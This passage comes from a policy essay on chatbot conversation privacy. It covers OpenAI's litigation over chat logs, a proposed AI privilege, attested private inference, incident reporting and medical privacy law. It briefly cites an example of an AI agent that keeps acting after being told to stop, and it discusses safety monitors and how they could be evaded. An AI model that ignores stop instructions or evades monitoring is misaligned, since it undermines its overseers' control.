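OpenAI's conduct in these lawsuits gives critics some support, because it used the shooter's conversations in its defence while asking the court to seal them. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's lawyers count more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help in their motion to dismiss the suits, and they accuse the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. OpenAI argued similarly in a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's claim that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. A company is entitled to defend itself with the record, but if the full record clears OpenAI, as it says, then it has a weak case for keeping that record from the public.

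Critics questioned OpenAI's privacy objection to an order in copyright litigation to produce twenty million de-identified conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) quotes Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called the objection a reasonable public relations reaction but not a reasonable legal one. He noted that the conversations would go to lawyers and experts for analysis, not to the public.

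Two later accusations would make the charge more serious if true. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organisations asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and for concealing, over two years, that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their work. OpenAI had told the court that it could not readily search its stored logs. In September two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they did, OpenAI would find it harder to argue in court that nobody else should read users' conversations.

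Businesses sometimes say openly that limits on disclosure serve their own interests. In a California case involving Snap, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that the Stored Communications Act protects "businesses and consumers" from burdensome disclosure demands. The Chamber wanted that protection to apply even when a business can access the messages for its own purposes.

The providers' reply, a serious one, is that most of the people in the logs have nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court brief that these users had no role or stake in the copyright case and no chance to object. By its account, more than 99.99% of the conversations had no specific relevance to the claims. Removing names would still leave details of people's finances or immigration status in the logs. In a letter to the court, OpenAI added that nobody would make Google hand over millions of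 irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order.

OpenAI also complained of a double standard. The New York Times had resisted handing over its own employees' chat logs, and the court had declined to order it to. OpenAI asked why people outside the case should get less protection than a party to it. The complaint is fair, but it also shows that OpenAI was willing to demand other people's chats when they helped its defence.

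The judges were not convinced. According to the law firm Jones Walker, District Judge Sidney Stein observed that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike the people in an earlier case whose phones the government had tapped. That is true but doesn't quite answer the objection. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a visa has chosen to tell OpenAI, but not a newspaper's lawyers, and she did nothing to bring about the lawsuit.

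Users can hardly make this argument themselves. When some tried to intervene against the earlier order to preserve logs, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, turned them down, according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. She treated privacy as a side issue in a copyright case. So the company is often the only party in court with the standing and the money to object, even when its motives are mixed.

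A provider's requests to a court are a better guide than its motives to whether it is using privacy as a shield. In the copyright case, OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations and hand them over, which would have protected uninvolved people and still given the publishers some evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it asked for blanket sealing, although the user was dead and nobody else had claimed a privacy interest. The charge of using privacy as a shield fits the Tumbler Ridge request much better than the copyright offer.

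### A privilege that only the user holds

Robbins's argument about corporate secrecy is strongest against a privilege that the provider can invoke. It is weaker against a statute that gives the privilege only to the user, or to her estate after her death, and makes an exception for lawsuits against the provider.

If the methotrexate patient sued, she could waive the privilege even without the exception. The exception would mostly help the provider, by letting it use the rest of the conversation if she released only the part that damaged its case. A protective order could keep the passage about her husband from the public.

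The exception matters more in the Tumbler Ridge cases because the plaintiffs are not the user. The shooter's estate might refuse to release her logs. Without the exception, the plaintiffs would have to rely on the rule that privilege does not cover requests for help with a crime. That rule might give them access to her requests for help with violence but not to her conversations about her mental health, which could show what OpenAI had reason to know. The exception would therefore have to cover suits by anyone the provider allegedly harmed, not only users.

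But an exception for every suit against the provider would be too broad. It would cover the copyright case and open the chats of millions of strangers. A better rule would lift the privilege only for conversations in which the alleged wrong took place. According to OpenAI, the news organisations and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations bear specifically on their claims, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of twenty million. Under that rule, OpenAI also could not use the contents of the other chats to show that people mostly use ChatGPT for harmless purposes.

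Someone other than the provider would have to find those conversations and assert the privilege for the absent users, especially if the publishers are right about the hidden search tools. The court could appoint an independent expert to run the search and a lawyer to represent those users.

Regulators would still need their own exception to read the chats. Even without one, British Columbia's privacy commissioner could ask for staff messages about whether to report the shooter, and an auditor could ask how often the filters had failed. Robbins's warning about operational data applies to a blanket privilege but much less to one this narrow.

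His argument about corporate secrecy therefore rules out Altman's open-ended proposal and is a good reason to reject any bill that, like Arizona's, doesn't specify who holds the privilege. A privilege that belongs to the user and has these exceptions avoids his objection.

His objection about lost evidence still holds, however, because most lawsuits don't involve the provider. In the custody dispute, the woman's questions about drinking might be the best evidence the court could get, and her privilege would keep them out. Defenders of the lawyer's privilege would reply that she might never have typed the questions without a privilege. Robbins doubts that, and whether he is right depends on how people behave with chatbots.

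## The case for chatbots whose operators cannot read conversations

A privilege and the statutes that Robbins prefers both govern chat logs that the provider can read. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that companies could protect users sooner by not keeping logs they can read. This requires no new law, and a court generally can't make a provider hand over text it can't read. Hackers and curious employees can't read the text either. According to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), the 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve chat logs covered even chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The court could override those choices only because OpenAI had the text.

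The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, agrees that technical protection can partly substitute for legal protection, but he doesn't think it can last without legal support. A government could order a provider to rebuild its software so that the provider can read future conversations, and the provider would need legal grounds to refuse. The design would also make it harder for the company to train models on chats, remember users between sessions or sell some kinds of advertising.

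He expects the technology to strengthen the case for legal protection, because people who know the company can't read their chats will confide more and will reasonably see any intrusion as serious. It might also help users in court, because it would remove one of Rakoff's reasons for ruling against Heppner, which was that the company was free to pass his chats on.

### How a private query works

Ordinary encryption does not stop the provider from reading conversations. OpenAI encrypts its business customers' content in transit, which protects it from eavesdroppers, and at rest, which protects stored copies from thieves. But usually the provider holds the keys, and its servers decrypt each message so that the model can answer it.

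A trusted execution environment is meant to close that gap. Suppose the woman with arthritis asks her methotrexate question to a chatbot that runs in one. Before her phone sends the question, it requests proof of which software the server is running, a step called attestation. The request includes a new random number so that nobody can reply with an old proof. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The phone then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. In the service that Phala, a vendor, describes in *Private Inference*, the customer's own software makes this check, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Phala's claims about what the server is running.

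The proof also confirms that an encryption key came from the protected hardware. Her phone encrypts the question with that key, and only the approved software can decrypt it. In the system that OpenGradient's *Private inference* describes, the encrypted question then passes through a relay run by a separate party. The relay can read the phone's network address but not the question.

The protected hardware decrypts the question in memory that the machine's operator can't inspect, and the model writes its answer there. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so those need the same protection as the main processor. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that uses commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware, attests both types of processor, and keeps a tamper-proof log of the software.

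The software encrypts the answer and returns it to her phone. OpenGradient's version also signs a code computed from the question, the answer and the time. Anyone who later has the full text can recompute the code, and a match would show that nobody had edited the exchange. When the session ends, the software erases its copy. She can't watch that happen, so she relies on the approved program having no function that saves the text or sends it elsewhere. Attestation only proves which program is running, so somebody competent has to inspect the program itself.

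The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* rates these systems below end-to-end encryption, in which only the people conversing can decrypt the messages. It points out that users still have to trust the chip manufacturer, the network operators and whatever system monitors for abuse. Ansari (2026) is more cautious in *Beyond Training*. He assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found the underlying technology for fifteen already in commercial production, but concluded that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates. A hostile company might subvert attestation or lie about which model it runs.

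A model that runs on the phone avoids most of these problems, because the question never leaves the device. But a phone can hold only a fairly small model, which may well make more dosing errors than a large one. Ansari also notes that controls that work through a provider are less effective when people run models on their own hardware. Neither design protects the copy on her phone. Her husband could read it if he knew her passcode, and his lawyer could demand it in a divorce.

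### What companies offer in late 2026

Meta has gone furthest among the big consumer services, with Incognito Chat, the WhatsApp mode that Christakis describes. It is also coming to the Meta AI app, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. Meta doesn't save the conversations, so users can't retrieve them later, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* explains. WhatsApp can still see that someone used the feature, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Meta published a technical white paper for outside review, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that critics have questioned the mechanism meant to let outsiders verify the system.

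Apple and Google also run private AI clouds. The privacy company Proton offers a chatbot called Lumo, which, according to T3's *Just how private are your ChatGPT conversations?*, uses Proton's encryption.

OpenAI has talked about encrypting ChatGPT for more than a year. In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that the company was "very serious" about it and would probably start with temporary chats, but had no timeline. That November OpenAI added client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device, to its long-term roadmap. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company's aim of making conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

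Ordinary ChatGPT users still don't have this protection. In October 2026 they got Locked Chats, which hides chosen conversations behind a PIN but doesn't change how OpenAI stores them or uses them for training (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*). The PIN would keep the woman's husband out of her chats, but a court could still obtain them.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman announced a trial of Private Inference on 25 November 2026. The product gives businesses more confidentiality by keeping their data encrypted while attested hardware processes it. Only a small group of business customers has access, and *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the product as an alpha version with no published price.

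### How anyone would learn of harm

If the provider can't read conversations, its staff can't review the logs after something goes wrong. They would have to learn of incidents in other ways, each of which works for only some kinds of harm.

A user can complain, and the woman can report what no filter could detect: that she took the drug every day, and why. But if her chat disappeared by default, the evidence was gone before she reached hospital. With a signed copy on her phone, she could give the chat to a regulator, who could check that she had not altered it. If the software signed each message separately, she could leave out the messages about her husband. Complaints still miss people who have died, people who wanted the harmful answer, and people who never suspect the chatbot, such as the man with bromide poisoning, who blamed his neighbour.

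Relatives, victims and hospitals can notice what the user doesn't, as the doctors did in the bromide case. They are good at spotting severe and unusual injuries, but they will miss harm that looks like ordinary illness and cases where nobody thinks to mention a chatbot. They also usually can't tell what the chatbot said. The families in Tumbler Ridge would have known about the shooting however OpenAI had designed its chatbot, but if the shooter had used one that stored no conversations, the families would probably have had none to cite in court.

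Outside testers can look for errors without reading users' conversations. They could put thousands of dosing questions to a model, with misspellings and missing details, and would probably find an error that occurs once in a few hundred answers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside groups that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Attestation could make such tests more useful by showing that users get the version the testers examined. But testers have to guess what people ask, so they may never try the long, wandering conversation in which a model loses track of the drug. They also can't learn how many people took a wrong dose.

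Automated checks come closest to replacing the logs. A second program inside the protected environment could read each conversation and release only a count or an alert. For example, it could compare every dose in an answer with a drug reference and report how often the two differ. A checker that relied on the same model might repeat the model's mistake. No checker would reliably catch a danger its designers had not thought of, such as replacing table salt with bromide.

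The results would also be hard to interpret. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous dosing error, and the checker catches 90% of these but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In ten million conversations it would raise about 10,900 alerts, of which only 900 would be real. Staff who can read the flagged chats can tell which alerts are real. Staff who see only the total would have to estimate the checker's error rate by running it on invented conversations, which might not resemble real ones. The software could instead ask users whether they would share a flagged exchange. That would help with honest mistakes, but someone planning a crime would be unlikely to agree.

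OpenAI has built something similar for businesses. Its zero data retention service keeps no prompts or answers after handling a request, and until recently its safety checks looked at each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content, for instance to appeal a penalty. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

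OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is mainly meant to find misuse, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, though one of OpenAI's examples is a failure of the AI itself, an agent that carries on after being told to stop. A plausible but wrong drug dose fits neither description, so it could pass unnoticed. The service also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* said in August that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published a white paper, planned for September.

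That month, Anthropic instead decided to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which it called "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It expected customers to dislike the rule and acknowledged a risk to its business, which makes its stated reason more credible. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

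But the provider need not hold that memory. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic announced a scheme in September that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, protected by the customer's keys, and sends alerts directly to the customer without Anthropic's staff reading anything. This makes sense for a bank with a security team, but with a consumer chatbot, the customer who receives the alert may be the person planning the violence, or a patient too ill to read it.

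For consumers, a chatbot that keeps no conversations could hide more from oversight than a legal privilege would, because a user can waive a privilege but can't recover a conversation that nobody kept. Keeping nothing also suits a provider that doesn't want a record of its mistakes. Letting users keep a signed copy that they control would remove much of this objection, and it seems a better default than automatic deletion, at least for people who don't share their phones.

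### Does scanning break the promise?

OpenAI's plan for encrypted ChatGPT includes "fully automated systems to detect safety issues". These systems could let "a small, highly vetted team" of human reviewers see conversations that involve threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, cybersecurity threats or similar dangers. This seems to contradict the promise that not even OpenAI could read the chats. If the software can send a conversation to a reviewer, a government could demand that it send more, and a false alarm would expose an innocent person's conversation to strangers.

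Supporters can reply that the provider could fix the scope of scanning in advance and let outsiders inspect it. If the scanner runs inside attested software, a change to its rules changes the software's fingerprint, and users' phones can refuse to connect until independent reviewers have approved the new version. The provider then can't secretly widen the search, which it could do on an ordinary server. OpenAI already runs automated detection over users' readable content, so a narrow, inspected scanner would improve privacy. It is unclear whether OpenAI plans this. Barczentewicz asks whether the detection would run on the device or in a trusted execution environment, and he wants companies to publish the technical details and allow external audits.

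This reply is convincing about secret changes but less so about the scanner's scope. Inspectors can confirm that a scanner is the one they approved, but if it is an AI model, they can't tell from its code which conversations it will treat as a threat to life. They would have to test it, and publishing the test results in full would help people evade it. A limit on how many conversations the software may release each day would be much easier to verify. It would also cap the damage from false alarms, but it could hold back a real emergency once the day's limit had been reached.

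Updates are another weak point, because a provider will need to change its scanner often and most people will accept whatever version their phone installs. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unresolved challenges. Private Safety Processing avoids part of the problem by never showing flagged text to staff, but OpenAI has not said that the ChatGPT version would work that way.

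Inspection also can't stop a government from openly ordering a wider search. Phones would detect the new software, but users could only accept it or stop using the service. Preventing such an order requires a statute, which is why Barczentewicz wants the law to protect the safeguards themselves.

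## The case for different rules for each recipient

People who argue for an AI privilege are mostly thinking of courts, while those who argue for incident reports are mostly thinking of regulators. The law could set separate rules for what information each recipient gets, in what form, and how the recipient may use it.

Several authors defend parts of this idea, mostly while working on other problems. Pustozerova and colleagues, who study attacks on AI agents, suggest as a "possible solution" that the detail in a report should depend on whether the report is for publication, reproducing the incident or a court case. Their paper draws on 23 experts, who don't necessarily endorse every part of it.

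Chatzipanagiotis's article *Incident Reporting and Investigation under the AI Act* (2026) concentrates on what recipients may do with a report. According to Ansari's summary, it recommends that the EU's system follow aviation in separating the reporting of incidents from liability for them and in setting up independent authorities to investigate. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the aviation rule, under which investigators of major accidents collect information only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or sue organisations.

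For India's telecoms industry, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends anonymised reports in a fixed format, controlled sharing, and possible liability protection for companies that report in good faith. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot's commentary on an AI incident reporting system called SAFE, proposes giving public-interest institutions de-identified lessons but no access to the confidential reports.

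These proposals protect different people. Separating reports from liability protects the reporter, which in the methotrexate case is the provider. The patient benefits only indirectly, if the provider reports more and fixes the fault sooner.

### When confidentiality and reporting collide

The two aims conflict only when a recipient needs information that it could also use to harm the user. Often it doesn't need that information. A regulator can investigate the wrong dose without knowing the woman's name or her thoughts about her marriage. Other recipients need sensitive information but don't need to use it against her. Researchers who match chat logs to hospital records need an identifier, but the law can forbid them to contact her or pass the data on.

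The remaining requests are made solely for the harmful use. If her husband's lawyer wants her questions about drinking for a custody hearing, the questions are useless without her name, and barring their use at the hearing would amount to refusing the request. Police investigating a user are in a similar position. Careful drafting can't resolve these conflicts, so legislators would still have to choose between a privilege and a judge's discretion, but for far fewer requests.

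The table gives one possible set of rules for the methotrexate case, with invented sanctions.

| Recipient | What it receives | Her identity | Permitted use | Sanction for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The drug, her question about the dose, the answer, any warning, the model version, the month and the injury | No, but the provider keeps a code that lets it contact her | Finding the cause, ordering a fix and warning the public | Prosecution of any official who leaks the report or tries to identify her |
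| Auditor | A random sample of conversations without names, and the results of the provider's filters | No | Checking whether the provider catches and reports such errors | Loss of the right to audit, and damages |
| Researcher | Counts of dosing questions and wrong answers, and matched hospital records if an ethics committee approves | A code, with the key in the hands of a separate body | Publishing rates of error and injury | Loss of access, and a fine |
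| Court, if she sues the provider | The whole log, with a protective order for the passage about her husband | Yes | Deciding her case | Punishment for contempt of court |
| Police | Nothing without a warrant | Only if the warrant covers it | Investigating the crime in the warrant | Exclusion of the evidence from trial |

The first report to the regulator can be short. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some facts, such as the number of users harmed, may be hard to assess at that stage and might fit better in a follow-up. They also ask whether a month and year are enough when nobody knows the exact date. Here they would be enough even if the date were known, and omitting the day would make the report harder to match with a hospital admission.

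If the regulator couldn't reproduce the error from the short report, an inspector could read the whole conversation at the provider's office and take away only notes on the cause. Under Chatzipanagiotis's proposal, the inspector could work for an independent investigator. The regulator would then get the findings without seeing the passage about her husband.

Publishing the reports is harder than sending them to a regulator. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with categories that each contain a good number of reports, because a rare combination of details could identify the patient. But broad categories can hide the danger. Suppose three people a year take methotrexate daily because of a chatbot, and the regulator merges any category with fewer than ten reports into a larger one. The three cases would be counted under something like "prescription drug errors", and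 a doctor who read the figures would learn nothing about methotrexate.

Adding random noise to the published counts can also hide individuals, but it has the same weakness. An error of two or three hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it is about as large as a count of three. The regulator could avoid this problem by issuing a warning about the drug that describes no patient.

Outsiders could also exploit the publication rules. With a threshold of ten, someone could file nine false reports in a narrow category and wait for the next set of figures. If the category appeared, it would have to include at least one real report. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that a company could use this kind of trick to learn about a competitor's incident. Counting only confirmed reports would make the trick much harder.

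A company that discloses little about an incident may still need to keep detailed records. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company needs to reconstruct an incident from the part it should disclose, and they want extensive logs. They warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. This approach needs a readable log somewhere, so it fits badly with a chatbot that keeps nothing, unless the user has a signed copy.

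The rules would also have to bind every company that holds a copy of a conversation. Ansari notes that Google's cloud platform logs prompts and answers for 60 days for certain models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of how long the model's developer keeps data. If a chatbot used one of these models through Google's platform, a law that bound only the chatbot company would not cover Google's copy.

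### Would the rules hold?

Permitted uses tend to expand once the data exists. An insurer might want to know which patients misuse their medicines, or a prosecutor might want to search the regulator's reports for possible poisonings. Each new use looks easy to add because somebody has already collected the data, and a legislature might need to amend only a line or two. The woman typed her question under the old rule and can't take it back. Something similar has already happened to ChatGPT users whose conversations became evidence in a copyright case that had nothing to do with them.

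A statute can slow this down by applying any new use only to later reports, setting a date for deleting old ones, and requiring a vote of the legislature before anyone else gets access. A later legislature could repeal those limits, so the best protection is to leave information out of the file. An insurer can't do much to her with only a drug, a dose and a month. The code that leads back to her would let it do much more, so the provider should destroy the code when the investigation ends.

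Hospitals and airlines have long reported safety problems under promises of this kind, so researchers can study how often uses expand by checking whether those reports have stayed out of unrelated proceedings. A good record would weaken the objection a lot but wouldn't remove it, because chat logs cover far more of a person's life than an accident report does, and more people would want them.

An agency that keeps its promises can still lose control of the reports. A hacker could steal them, or a journalist could request them under a freedom of information law. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident in a system whose operator must report it, hoping that the report will disclose confidential information.

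Legislators can exempt the reports from records requests, but a blanket exemption would also hide the provider's mistakes. The Indian telecoms proposal would go further and conceal the identity of whoever reports. That might produce more reports, but if the rule covered chatbot companies, patients couldn't learn which chatbot had given the wrong dose. It would be better to exempt the user's words and medical details, and to publish the provider's name and what its chatbot got wrong. An exemption doesn't protect the reports from theft. Evidence is needed on how often agencies leak, but the harm from any one leak depends mostly on what is in the file, which is another reason to keep the regulator's copy short.

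Users would have to take much of this on trust. A phone can check which software a server is running before it sends a message, but it can't check what an official does with a report six months later. The law could make recipients record who opens each file and why, and let users see that record and claim damages. This works for the court's copy, which has the woman's name on it. But a regulator that doesn't know whose report it holds can't tell her who has read it. Any notice would have to go through the provider, which would then need to keep the code for longer. An independent inspector could check a sample of files for all users, but users would have to trust the inspector.

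This is an objection of principle for anyone who thinks an unverifiable promise gives no protection, and evidence won't resolve it. Researchers can study whether many users feel that way and tell chatbots less as a result.

Confidentiality might also help a provider under-report. The provider writes the report, usually holds the only full log, and can describe the overdose as the patient's own mistake. If nobody else is allowed to see the log, that account is hard to contradict.

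One reply is to make honest reporting less risky for companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near-misses liability protection or regulatory credit for good faith. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. They cite European aviation as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the person who reports. The fear of lawsuits matters most for the root cause analysis, which is the most useful part of a report. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would commit companies to giving authorities this analysis for serious incidents. If plaintiffs could read it, the company's lawyers would want it to be vague.

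But liability protection could easily go too far. A pilot who reports a mistake may risk her job, whereas a provider that reports a dosing error mainly risks having to compensate the people it hurt. If reporting brought immunity from lawsuits, the woman couldn't sue the provider for compensation. A narrower rule would keep the report and the root cause analysis out of court but let her use the chat log and any staff messages from before the incident. Providers would have less reason to report than under full immunity, since a public warning could still alert patients to claims they didn't know they had. That drawback seems worth accepting to preserve her claim.

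Incentives also can't reveal what a provider leaves out. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends that policymakers support independent databases to cross-check companies' reports. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, and a hospital stay for a low blood count rarely makes the news. Reports from hospitals and patients would be a better check. Drug regulators already collect reports of side effects, and Ansari sees a lesson for AI in this, because a regulator can run the reporting system itself instead of leaving it to the company.

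A regulator with two independent sources could estimate how much a provider under-reports. Suppose hospitals report 40 injuries from one chatbot's dosing errors, the provider reports 100, and 20 cases appear in both sets. The provider has reported half of the hospitals' cases. If it has also reported half of all cases, there were about 200 injuries, and it left out 100. The true total is probably higher, because severe injuries are more likely to appear in both sets, which makes the provider's coverage look better than it is. Matching the cases would require details such as the drug, the month and the region, but usually not the patients' names.

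## How medicine keeps patients' secrets and still reports harm

Medicine already gives different people access to different parts of a patient's information. An American court usually can't see a therapist's notes, but a government inspector can read a surgeon's notes, and a drug company can report a side effect without naming the patient. Judges and legislators made these rules separately, decades apart, so lawmakers could copy some of them for chatbots without the others.

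### The psychotherapist privilege

The federal privilege for therapy dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot and killed Ricky Allen, who she said was about to stab another man. Allen's relatives testified that he was unarmed. His family sued and learned that Redmond had attended about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker after the shooting. They asked for the notes, but Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, even when the trial judge ordered it. The judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the family $545,000.

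An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed that the notes were privileged. The Supreme Court reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness with an exam and tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. Like defenders of the lawyer's privilege, it thought courts would lose little evidence, because patients would say less to their therapists without the privilege. All 50 states already had some form of it.

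Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before it had a privilege, and whether patients had been paying to lie to their analysts. He argued that most people would miss their mother's advice more than a therapist's, yet no privilege covers what they tell their mother. He also objected that the majority had no evidence that many patients worry about lawsuits. The majority's empirical support was mostly a footnote referring to studies cited by psychiatrists' and psychologists' associations, which wanted the privilege.

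A chatbot can't examine anyone, so even its answer to a question about arthritis depends on what the patient types. This gives the Court's contrast between physical and mental treatment an odd result. If dependence on candour justifies a privilege, the case for one is stronger for the methotrexate conversation than for a visit to a rheumatologist.

The Court also extended the privilege to licensed social workers, partly because their clients include people who can't afford a psychiatrist. Supporters of an AI privilege make much the same argument about access. But Scalia objected that social workers do many other jobs, so someone would have to decide which parts of a conversation counted as therapy. Robbins makes the same objection to a privilege for chatbots.

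The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this because patients have to know in advance whether a conversation is protected. It repeated its earlier warning that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". Robbins's alternative to an AI privilege has the same problem, because judges would decide each request after the conversation. His scheme could limit the damage from disclosure, but if the Court was right, it would do little to make people more candid.

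The Court expected the privilege to give way when only the therapist's disclosure could avert serious harm. According to the reference chapter *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, some federal courts have since recognised such an exception, while others reject it because a duty to warn is different from permission to testify. Under the second view, a therapist could warn an intended victim, as California's *Tarasoff* ruling may require, and still refuse to testify against the patient.

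### What HIPAA lets hospitals disclose

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally requires a hospital to get a patient's permission before disclosing her information, except to treat her, collect payment or run the hospital. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, in eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, lists many further exceptions by purpose. Most of these permit disclosure but don't require it, and any duty to report comes from other laws.

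A hospital may report injuries and diseases to a public health authority. It may also report a side effect or a defect to the company responsible for a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

HIPAA has an oversight exception that allows agencies overseeing health care to read patient records for audits, inspections and licensing. The exception generally doesn't cover investigations of a patient, unless they concern the patient's health care or claim for health-related benefits. An inspector could read the woman's chart to find out whether a hospital had given her too much methotrexate, but a tax investigator couldn't use the exception to search it for evidence against her.

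An independent board can let researchers use patients' records without the patients' permission. If it is a privacy board, at least one member must have no ties to the hospital or the researchers, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part. Researchers planning a study may look through records but may not take any of the information away.

When a judge orders disclosure, a hospital may hand over only what the order covers. When a lawyer demands records without a judge's order, the hospital needs assurance that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or has sought a protective order. The protective order must bar any use of the records outside the case and require their return or destruction when the case ends. Even if HIPAA had covered the ChatGPT logs in the copyright case, this rule would not have entitled users to notice, because a judge had ordered the disclosure.

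HIPAA lets hospitals tell police more than many patients probably assume. If police ask for help identifying or finding a suspect, a hospital may give them his name, address, blood type and type of injury without a warrant. It may also disclose information without being asked, to avert a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety.

A "minimum necessary" rule limits most of these disclosures to what the purpose requires. A hospital reporting the overdose could give the drug, the dose and the blood count but would have no reason to mention the woman's marriage. The rule doesn't apply to clinicians sharing information for treatment or to disclosures that another law requires.

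The hospital can report the harm without being certain that the product caused it. The FDA would lose many useful reports if hospitals had to wait for certainty. Establishing the cause nearly always requires going back to the hospital, which may then have to contact the patient. For the same reason, a chatbot regulator might need the code that the provider uses to identify the user.

HIPAA no longer applies to patient data once a hospital has removed enough identifying detail. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two accepted methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Under Expert Determination,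 a qualified person determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

Safe Harbor would remove the month of the woman's injury, which a regulator may need in order to match her case with a hospital's report. HIPAA also allows a limited data set, which can keep dates and towns. The recipient must agree not to identify or contact the patients and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. A limited data set would work better than full de-identification for matching chat logs to hospital records. But deleting a fixed list of identifiers works better on forms than on long personal passages, such as an account of someone's marriage, which are common in chat logs.

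### Reports about drugs and devices

Federal law requires companies and some institutions to report harm from drugs and medical devices. Doctors and patients can also report problems to the FDA, but usually don't have to.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | A serious side effect that the drug's label doesn't cover | FDA | 15 calendar days |
| Device manufacturer | A death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
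| Hospital or nursing home | A death that a device may have caused | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | A serious injury that a device may have caused | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The drug company normally identifies the patient by a code instead of her name. Before publishing a device report, the FDA removes personal and medical details whose release would invade the patient's privacy, including an implant's serial number. It also removes trade secrets and the names of people who reported voluntarily. A patient who asks for the report can see everything in it about herself.

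A report is not an admission of fault. If it were, companies' lawyers would want to wait for proof, but companies have to report even when they only suspect a connection between their product and the harm. Federal law also bars private litigants from using device reports from hospitals and nursing homes in a civil case, unless whoever made the report knew that it contained false information. The patient can still sue and use her own medical record.

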